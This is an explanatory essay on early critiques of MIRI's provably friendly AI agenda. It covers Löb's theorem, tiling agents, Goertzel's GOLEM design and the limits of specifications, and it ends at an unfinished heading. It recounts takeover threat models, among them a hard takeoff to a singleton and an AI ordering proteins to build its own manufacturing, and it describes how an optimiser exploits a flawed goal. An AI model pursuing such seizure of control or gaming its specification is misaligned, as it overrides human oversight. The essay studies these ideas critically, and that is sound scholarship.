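# Early critiques of the provably friendly AI agenda and how they aged

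## What was the provably friendly AI agenda, and who argued against it?

Provably friendly AI was a research agenda of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded in 2000. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its staff thought that the first machine with far more than human intelligence would probably take control of the world's future, whether or not anyone intended that. They concluded that its designers had to get its goals right before switching it on, and needed something like a mathematical proof that those goals would stay the same as the machine rewrote its own code. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. Critics used the word "provably" more often than the institute did.

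The critics were few and wrote mostly on blogs, forums and personal web pages. They included an economist, a charity evaluator and several people who were trying to build AI. Two of the critics later co-founded leading AI laboratories, Shane Legg with DeepMind and Dario Amodei with Anthropic.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work at a human level or above, is possible. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short introduction for newcomers, MIRI declined to forecast when AGI would arrive.

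Such a machine would then improve itself. In the paper of the same name, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues traced this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would keep finding further improvements and quickly far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The usual reason for expecting an AI to improve itself is that greater ability helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts this reasoning. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), he calls self-improvement a standard part of accounts of AI catastrophe but argues that it is much less likely than most people assume.

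If each improvement speeds up the next, a small lead could become an enormous one before any rival reacts. A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours to weeks, inside one project. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, imagined an AI that works out how to design proteins, orders them by courier and has its own molecular manufacturing in about a week. He presented this as one scenario he had thought of, and added that a smarter mind might find a faster route. He also compared the leading AI with *Homo sapiens*, which crossed some threshold slightly before its cousins and ended up with all the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, a single global decision-maker that no rival can challenge. Yudkowsky refused to give a precise probability, but he thought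 sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not.

From there, the winner's utility function determines what happens. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. Yudkowsky explained its importance with a car ride. A visitor to a strange city cannot predict which turns a local friend will take to the airport, but can confidently predict that they will arrive there. Similarly, people might foresee none of a powerful AI's moves and still foresee the result, if they knew its goal.

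On this view, most aims an AI could have would be fatal to humanity. Human minds are a small part of the space of possible minds, and an AI from elsewhere in that space could kill everyone out of indifference rather than hostility, because it would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies. The AI must therefore have the right utility function from the start and keep it.

The strongest form of the conclusion requires all of these steps, so critics who agreed about little else could each attack a different one. Yudkowsky did hedge the step about a sharp jump. He wrote that if no jump came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly, and that preparing for the extreme case would still have been worthwhile.

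### The founding texts

The first long statement of the agenda was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published in June 2001. It defined Friendly AI by behaviour, requiring that AI systems that make plans in the real world benefit humans and not harm them, however far their abilities exceed ours. Yudkowsky ruled out any safety method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method might work for a while and then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's goals, which he did not specify precisely. One of his summaries was an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, but he warned that this made sense to fellow humans and would mean little to a young AI.

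At that time Yudkowsky still meant to press ahead quickly. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he worked out what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done. He had built careful arguments for accepting the risk of going forward without full knowledge, and he now saw that the risk would have killed him. He concluded that he should not proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". Being more careful than the competition was not enough, because that would not make the AI safe. This attitude explains much of the later desire for proof.

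*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for the AI. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity. Under CEV, the AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation: "spread" for how unpredictable it is, "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are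 now. If the result was too chaotic, a young Friendly AI was supposed to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

In a 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list, where much of this early discussion took place, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's extrapolated volition could change its own workings or choose to write a different AI program. A proof of stability would therefore have to protect a procedure for finding out what people want, which is stranger than protecting a fixed list of values.

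Yudkowsky also thought the hard part was finding any form of goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species. His examples of failure were an AI that fills the solar system with ever larger numbers standing for its reward, and an AI trained to make humans smile that covers everything in tiny smiley faces. He thought keeping a well-specified goal fixed in a machine that modifies itself was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". That ranking did not last, and by 2013 stable self-modification was at the centre of MIRI's technical work. MIRI's researchers had run into what they called the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in logic over whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

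In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky also wrote of finding the funding and the people and setting a superintelligence in motion before anyone else threw together something that merely improved itself. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued against this plan at the time. He returned to it in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) and in the comments below the post, where he distinguished the plan from MIRI's later idea of an AI built for one limited task.

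The 2006 text was a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky announced it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links to it from the 2001 document. Oxford University Press published the final chapter in 2008. In it, Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the AI does not work as its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, in which it works as planned but the plan was wrong. He thanked Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson and Bill Hibbard, all of them public critics at some point, for their comments on the draft.

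MIRI's technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, followed in December 2014. They wrote of "aligning" superintelligence with human interests, and divided the work into designing highly reliable agents, making agents that tolerate their designers' errors, and specifying values. MIRI later gave up hope of finishing such a theory in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares now argue on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should race to build superintelligence.

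### Why proof seemed necessary

A common objection to Friendly AI was that a clever enough machine would edit out its good goals. Yudkowsky answered that being able to change one's goals is no reason to do it. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. An AI with good goals would have the same reason to protect them. It could still damage them by mistake, and this danger was the reason for seeking proof. An outside researcher described the problem in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* as how to build an agent that pursues some goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably still pursues the same goal afterwards.

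The argument from repeated self-modification is that a small risk of damaging an AI's goals at each rewrite becomes a large one over many rewrites. Suppose each rewrite has a chance *p* of damaging the goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). If *p* is one in a million and *n* is a billion, the chance of survival is about e^(−1000), or a decimal point followed by 434 zeros and then a 5. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky spoke of a billion modifications without giving a rate. At the same rate, the goals would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million rewrites. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion, *p* could be at most about one in 100 billion.

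Testing can hardly establish a rate that low, because an engineer would need some 300 billion independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a post introducing his paper with Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky concluded that statistical testing is unsuitable for any modification that could cause a catastrophe, such as a change to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals.

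With proofs, by contrast, the billionth theorem is as reliable as the first if the axioms are true and the checking is sound. If the axioms are false, everything may fail, but this risk does not grow with the number of rewrites. If the axioms have a probability *q* of being wrong, the chance of survival stays near 1 − *q* throughout.

Yudkowsky took his model from chip design. Engineers cannot patch a chip after it is sold, so they prove that a chip with 155 million transistors is correct. A human chooses the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program fills in the formal proof, and a simple verifier checks every line. An AI that combined the human's inventiveness with the verifier's reliability might check its own redesigns the same way. He offered this as one possible route but did not develop it.

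The arithmetic assumes that the chance of error is constant and independent across rewrites. If an AI gets better at checking its own work, the chance of error falls from one rewrite to the next, and its goals can survive even an endless series of rewrites if the separate chances add up to a small total. If the errors have common causes, the goals survive more often than the formula implies. A constant, independent error rate is fatal over a billion rewrites, but the arithmetic can't establish whether a real AI would have such an error rate or need a billion rewrites of the dangerous kind.

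### What Yudkowsky did and did not promise

Critics often thought the agenda sought certainty, which Yudkowsky repeatedly denied. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), the software engineer Joshua Fox and the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala weighed a small chance of achieving "100% safety" against a better chance of achieving something less. Yudkowsky gave his bluntest denial in reply, calling this a strawman. He wrote that his method was not completely safe either, but that without it the failure probabilities would accumulate until doom was certain. He argued that someone content with a plan that seemed to have a 40 per cent chance of working would never examine it closely enough to discover that the real chance was about zero.

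He also limited what the proofs would cover. In the tiling post he suggested something like proof for certain kinds of self-modification during some stages of an AI's development. Self-modification happens on a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment compared with the world outside it. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained that the institute wanted strong guarantees about the AI's motivations but did not expect them for the results of its tactics. A Friendly AI might still misjudge the weather or lose a negotiation, but its goals should stay the same after an upgrade.

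In October 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, pressed Yudkowsky on how strong a guarantee he wanted. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that he would gladly accept a 99.999 per cent guarantee, but did not believe that a statistical testing procedure could reach even 90 per cent. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case something breaks. Yudkowsky thought the real problem was harder than that.

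So his claim for proof was fairly modest, and much of the dispute was about his very strong claim against every other approach.

### The critics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a critique of the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI in 2003. Hibbard (2005) then criticized CEV in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He thought it was an improvement but still left several of his earlier points unanswered. In 2006, Shane Legg, a doctoral student in Switzerland working on the theory of machine intelligence, questioned on his blog whether anyone could prove an AI friendly. According to an account cited in Dai's post, a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 had introduced Legg to the idea of AGI.

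In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky at length on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where both wrote. They argued about whether a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world, and MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

In 2001, Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But by 2010 he was leading OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and published an essay against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea".

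Holden Karnofsky considered the institute as a possible recipient of donations. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the organisations where donations do the most good. In a phone call in May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up together, he asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, whether it had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little of its research output, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. Karnofsky published his long critique on the forum *LessWrong* in 2012.

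Fox and Sotala, writing in 2013, sympathised with the agenda but worried about what would happen if less careful builders finished first. In a 2014 conference paper, Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist at Wells College, attacked the stories in which a superintelligent machine pursues a badly worded goal to an absurd end.

### The meeting of October 2013

Most of these exchanges took place in writing, but on 27 October 2013 three of the sceptics met in person with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who spoke for MIRI. The three were Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Karnofsky opened by admitting that they often told one another MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why.

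Yudkowsky answered in the transcript that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission was to handle it. He had never had much hope that a random AGI project could be made safe by handing it a set of results thirty years later. The project would need to have worked with the right level of concern from the start, though it did not have to be at MIRI. Muehlhauser added that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a very different design from the safety-first kind MIRI was studying.

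MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript with a summary of the disagreements that Steinhardt drafted. Yudkowsky thought the draft expressed his view poorly on several points and supplied his own wording, which Steinhardt mostly kept. A couple of items were cut because the participants could not agree on how to phrase them. The summary therefore gives Yudkowsky's positions largely in his own words, and Karnofsky's and Amodei's in Steinhardt's words, with their approval. Two more conversations followed in January 2014. The one with Karnofsky on the 16th was about existential risk strategy, and the one with Steinhardt on the 21st covered directions for Friendly AI research, among other topics.

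## Can anyone prove that a self-improving AI will keep its goals?

Several early critics thought the proof Yudkowsky wanted was impossible in principle. Yudkowsky described it in a comment that Goertzel reproduced in a series of blog posts, including *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). The proof would show that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it preserves this whole property, including the part about preserving it, each time it modifies itself.

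### Gödel, Penrose and Rice

Hibbard raised the logical objection in December 2005. Every proof has to be written in a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hibbard also drew on the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that a machine based on a consistent system must be less capable than a human. Hibbard accepted that this argument does not cover every AI, because an AI need not be based on a consistent system. But he thought that an AI whose behavior was formally proved would probably have to be based on the same consistent system as the proof, and so would be less capable than a human.

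Gödel's theorem shows that some truths are unprovable, but it gives no reason to think that the stability of a particular program is among them. The step from Penrose treats the system in which engineers reason about a program as if it were the way the program itself reasons. An engineer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move by checking the routine that lists its legal moves. The proof holds whether the program chooses among those moves by deduction, by guesswork or at random, and it does not limit how well the program plays. Few logicians accept Penrose's argument anyway, because it assumes that people can know that their own reasoning is consistent. Hibbard had a stronger point when he complained that the institute had published no details of its plan, since in 2005 there was no proof to check.

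A related objection uses Rice's theorem (1953). No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Given any program M, one can write a second program that runs M in isolation and then does something unsafe if M ever finishes. The second program is safe exactly when M runs for ever. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any program runs for ever, and Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

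AI developers do not have to accept arbitrary programs, however. If a short filter blocks every proposed action that is not on a fixed list, a few lines are enough to prove that the program never acts off the list, even if no one can predict what the planner behind the filter will propose. Keeping to the list may not make the program safe. In the same way, a self-modifying AI could adopt only those rewrites for which it finds a proof, though it would then reject some harmless ones. That loss might be large, but Rice's theorem does not determine its size.

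*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, treating a rewrite as a computable operation that turns one program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. The paper accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, but concludes that this verification stays valid only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

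The first claim follows fairly directly from Rice's theorem and has the same limit, since it concerns a checker that must give the right verdict on every program. The conclusion is too strong, because the filtered program can keep rewriting its planner indefinitely and behave differently each time, and the same short proof covers every version as long as the filter stays in place. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such filters as a sacrifice of generality, but a system can give up some actions and still be able to learn anything.

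### Legg's theorem about powerful predictors

In 2006 Legg posted on his blog a sketch of a proof that nobody could prove an AI friendly. The sketch did not hold up, but a separate result of his from the same year did. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), he asked how complicated a very general learning program has to be, and he later included the result in his doctoral thesis.

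Legg's predictors are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity *n* or less must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. For any predictor, one can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by running it and writing down the opposite of each guess. The program that does this is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

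The second theorem is that in any given formal system there is a number *m* such that, for every *n* above *m*, no one can prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences up to complexity *n*, although such predictors exist. If someone could, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that succeeds, and print the predictor it describes. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus a few more to write down *n*, but the predictor it printed would have complexity at least *n*, which is a contradiction once *n* is large. Legg estimated that *m* would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of plain text. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", and that the same holds for agents that learn from rewards, since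 they have to predict which actions will earn them.

The theorem rules out proofs that an AI is powerful, but not proofs that it will keep its goals, however powerful it turns out to be. Yudkowsky needed only the second kind of proof, and could have tested how well the system predicts. Goertzel made a looser version of Legg's point in his March 2010 posts, writing that an AGI might contain more information than any axiom system a human could understand, so people could not follow proofs about many of its properties. But this does not rule out proofs about all of its properties, and the designer can choose which properties to build in.

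Legg's own paper also narrows the theorem's reach, because all of the difficulty comes from sequences that take an enormous number of steps to compute. Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2^*n* steps. This predictor is very general, but it works by running every program up to a certain length, and it could need about 10^60 steps to guess the symbol after the first hundred. What remains of the argument is an unproven forecast, which may well be right, that any learner fast enough to be useful will be too messy to analyse.

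### Goertzel's GOLEM

Goertzel made that forecast explicitly. In his essay against the "Scary Idea", carried on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that high intelligence on realistic hardware would require "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He based this on neuroscience, his practical work on AGI and his theoretical work. He allowed one possible exception, his own GOLEM design, which he thought might lead to a provably safe AGI but would waste far too much computation to be practical.

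GOLEM stands for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture. A friend from China had told Goertzel that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals, and the design works much like that. An operating program controls what the system does. A searcher looks for better operating programs, a predictor estimates the future each would lead to, and a goal evaluator outside the system scores those futures. The system then switches to the candidate with the highest expected score. It can also replace its searcher and predictor. A hard-wired tester scores each new predictor by how well it would have forecast the system's recorded past. The tester, the top-level program that runs the procedure and the evaluator stay fixed, and the goals the evaluator scores include keeping this arrangement intact.

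Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its goals, as long as the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He got partway through a proof. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* mentions some "pretty weak" theorems that he had sketched in the margins of a book and had not found time to type up.

Readers on a mailing list raised two difficulties. Mike Tintner objected that a mind that can never undergo a real conversion, say from religion to atheism, is not a general intelligence. Goertzel replied with the example of a man whose only goal is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. If the god asks for new science and works of art, the man can be as inventive as he likes in producing them. The researcher Abram Demski asked whether the evaluator could be a simple program, since it has to judge whole futures. If it needs an AGI to improve it, that AGI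 needs an evaluator too, and so on. Following Demski's suggestion, Goertzel had the searcher learn fast approximations of a slow, fixed evaluator. This saves computation but weakens the guarantee, because an approximation can be wrong about the futures that matter.

In March 2010, Goertzel thought that preserving goals was probably not very hard if the designer accepted some limits on self-modification. His later pessimism was about how much computation this would require. The chess program shows that a proof can be possible even when actions are unpredictable, so his claim holds only if efficient minds are also unpredictable in their goals. In his IEET essay, he gives no argument for this beyond his experience as a designer. He also doesn't show that the fixed evaluator is the reason GOLEM needs so much computation. Searching through programs and simulating their consequences would take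 a lot of computation with or without a guarantee.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could rewrite everything, including the part that approves rewrites. Such an AI has to reason about whether to trust its successor. MIRI's own researchers ran into this problem, which was more specific than any the critics had described. GOLEM avoids it by keeping its core fixed.

The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that T proves □φ → φ only when T already proves φ. This is surprising, because □φ → φ means only that if T proves φ, then φ is true. The proof uses a technique of Gödel's to construct a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then φ".

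1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can carry out the same reasoning about its own proofs, so it proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T can verify that any proof it has is a proof, so it proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2 this gives □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L.
5. So T proves L, and therefore □L, and therefore φ.

If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

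Now suppose an AI acts only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. It considers building a successor that uses T and follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, it can verify that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it must also get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". That step is □φ → φ, and T proves it only for actions that T already proves safe. The AI would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, but the point of building a cleverer successor is that it can do things its parent cannot work out in advance. In their 2013 tiling-agents paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the requirement to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions the Vingean principle,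 and the problem as a whole the Löbian obstacle.

The AI could trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T+1 be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same principle about T+1, and so on. An AI that uses T+5 can approve a successor that uses T+4, which can approve one that uses T+3. After five generations, the successor uses plain T and can't approve another in this way. Starting with a larger number only delays this. Even an AI with infinitely many such principles has to give its successor a finite number, so its line of successors also eventually reaches T.

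Each generation would also be worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. Standard arithmetic can prove, for any given height, that the player beats every hydra of that height, but it can't prove the single statement that the player beats hydras of every height. The next stronger system can prove that statement because it includes the assumption that all those separate proofs are sound.

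One simple remedy is to order the AI to accept any successor that follows the same rule. This preserves the rule, but the AI can never improve its logic, and it accepts the successor without proof that the successor's actions will be safe. Another remedy is to count an action as acceptable if it is safe *or* if T proves it acceptable. This fails completely. By that definition, T proves that anything provably acceptable is acceptable. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves every action acceptable, so the AI may take any action.

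None of this shows that a self-improving AI's goals will drift. Someone outside the machine can reason about T using a stronger system. The obstacle is that the most obvious design for a careful self-improver would not build a successor that reasons with a system as strong as its own.

### What MIRI's mathematics achieved

The tiling-agents paper is named after floor tiles because an agent that builds a similar agent, which builds another, repeats a pattern. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build such a chain without loss of strength, but both have odd side effects.

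The first uses an endless series of systems, T0, T1, T2, ..., each of which trusts the next. Without precautions the series is inconsistent, because T0 can copy its own proofs up one level and so ends up trusting itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore added a condition: the *n*th system trusts the next one only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. T0 can check this for any single number but cannot prove it for all numbers at once, so the copying fails and the series is consistent. No system in it is weaker than T. But T0 proves that *some* number encodes such a proof, so an AI that reasoned this way would wrongly believe that standard set theory is inconsistent.

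The second way introduces a whole number *k* whose value the agents never learn. If a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps, provided *k* is above zero. People outside the system can show that *k* may be as large as they like, so there is no limit on how long the line of agents can run. It is hard to say what *k* would mean to a real AI, or why one should believe in it.

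In June 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft paper on probabilistic reflection that relaxed the demand for certainty. A formal system cannot contain a full definition of its own truth, but they showed that it can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be very nearly right. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but not that it is exactly 0.7. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested a way past the obstacle. Neither work described an agent that used such reasoning to approve a successor, and the reflective system also cannot be computed in practice.

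Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI presented in 2016, dealt with uncertainty about mathematics itself. Someone who has not calculated the 3,000th decimal digit of pi may reasonably give a probability of one in ten that it is a 3, even though the answer is already fixed. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The usual argument for its rules is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Garrabrant and colleagues used a weaker test, in which the reasoner's probabilities act as prices and no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They gave an algorithm that passes this test and showed that it comes to hold sensible beliefs about its own future beliefs.

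The algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, add that its early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. They also point out that the framework does not support a suitable version of the decision theory they wanted to use for self-modification. So by 2016 MIRI had a good account of how to be uncertain about mathematics, but no theorem that an agent reasoning this way would keep its goals.

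### Tiling results since 2025

Small-scale work on the problem continued. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) reported that a basic version of tiling seems to work if the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than proving safety itself. He noted that another writer had suggested the same approach thirteen years earlier.

Instead of proof-based agents, Demski and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. In one version, the agent chooses a single plan in advance that covers every situation. Such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided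 that its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. This is easy to prove, because for every plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and therefore scores the same. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, since an agent that decides everything in advance never has to trust a later self.

Their main theorem says that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes each choice separately and does not know what it will choose later also never strictly prefers to modify itself. Each self-modification may change only one response to one situation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its future best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe the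 results as mathematical sketches and write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer much practical advice.

The theorems also cover only half of the original worry. They give conditions under which an agent has no motive to change itself, but the argument from repeated self-modification was about mistakes that accumulate over many rewrites. In Demski and colleagues' model, every self-modification works exactly as the agent intends, so an agent cannot damage its own goals through a programming error.

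## Would a proof of safety cover what people mean by safety?

Even a valid proof that an AI keeps its goals would not show that they are the right goals. Such a proof applies to a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do, which people have to write. In his 2010 IEET essay, Goertzel doubted that anyone could write one for friendliness. He called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and thought people grasp it mostly through practice and empathy rather than anything they could put into words. Someone might therefore prove that a certain kind of AGI always achieves goal G and still not know how to define "safety" as G.

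Goertzel also objected that proofs about real computers depend on physics, which scientists sometimes revise radically, so a proof's relevance "might go out the window" at the next revision. This objection is weaker, because new physical theories have mostly agreed with the old ones wherever the old ones were well tested, and computer chips work under well-tested conditions.

Yudkowsky agreed that human values are complex, and had proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) instead of a fixed list of values. Goertzel thought CEV was "incredibly infeasible". CEV also doesn't remove the difficulty, since someone would still have to define in code what it means for a person to know more or think better.

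### A correct proof about a water tank

Suppose a controller fills a 100-litre water tank that feeds a boiler. Once a minute it reads the level and either opens the inlet, which adds 5 litres, or keeps it shut. The engineers specify that the level must never exceed 90 litres, so they program the controller to open the inlet when the level is 85 litres or less and keep it shut otherwise. If the level is at most 85, adding 5 litres brings it to at most 90. If it is above 85, the inlet stays shut and the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at 90 litres or less therefore never goes above 90.

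The proof is correct, but the engineers left out of their specification that the tank must not run dry. A controller that never opens the inlet also meets that specification. If they had asked an optimising program for the cheapest controller that meets it, the program would probably have returned that one.

They could add that the level must never fall below 20 litres. To prove this, they need to know the most water the boiler can draw. If it never draws more than 3 litres a minute, the original controller meets this requirement, because the tank gains at least 2 litres in any minute when the inlet is open, and the inlet is shut only when the tank is nearly full. But if someone later connects a second boiler, the tank can run dry even though the theorem is still true. If the gauge sticks at 80, the controller keeps adding water and the tank overflows within about ten minutes.

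Many experts could check the proof without finding any of these faults, but testing the do-nothing controller for an afternoon would reveal that the lower limit is missing.

Real specifications have failed more completely than this. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalled a designer who had a formula that was supposed to express the security of his operating system. Lipton showed him that the formula was a theorem of set theory, true of any function, so proving it established nothing about the system. The designer, unembarrassed, said they would have to find another formula to prove.

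### The comparison with cryptography

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that someone would offer a proof that an AI design was safe, and that the proof or its definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. Dai pointed out that this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research on how to write such proofs. He expected friendliness to be much harder to prove than security.

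Muehlhauser collected examples in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). One is an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979 with a proof that anyone who can efficiently decrypt its messages can also factor *n*, a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Cryptographers assumed that factoring such numbers is hard, though nobody had proved it, and called the system "provably secure". Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

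The attack is simple enough to do by hand. In Rabin's system, the sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by *n*. The key's owner decrypts it by finding a square root of that remainder, and there are usually four. If *n* is 77, which is 7 × 11, the attacker can pick 10, square it to get 100, and send the remainder, 23. The owner may well answer 45, because 45² is 2,025, which also leaves a remainder of 23. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. That reveals the secret primes, which let the attacker read every message. The attack works about half the time, and the attacker can repeat it.

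Rabin's proof was correct, but his definition of security did not cover an attacker who could get the owner to decrypt messages. The proof showed how to turn any method of decrypting into a method of factoring, which gave such an attacker a way to break the system.

Muehlhauser's other examples include attackers who learned secrets from a system's error messages or power consumption, which the security definitions had left out. Sometimes the proof itself was wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed it was easy to break. A cryptography research assistant, commenting under the post by Fox and Sotala, recalled a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

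Proofs that ordinary algorithms are correct seem to fail less often than proofs that cryptographic systems are secure. Programmers can run a sorting program and notice mistakes, and it is easy to say what a sorted list is. Friendliness has neither advantage. Cryptographic systems also face attackers who search for gaps in the definition of security. A friendly AI would not want to search for such gaps, but an AI that strongly optimises a slightly wrong goal might exploit the error as thoroughly as an attacker would.

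### Karnofsky's first objection

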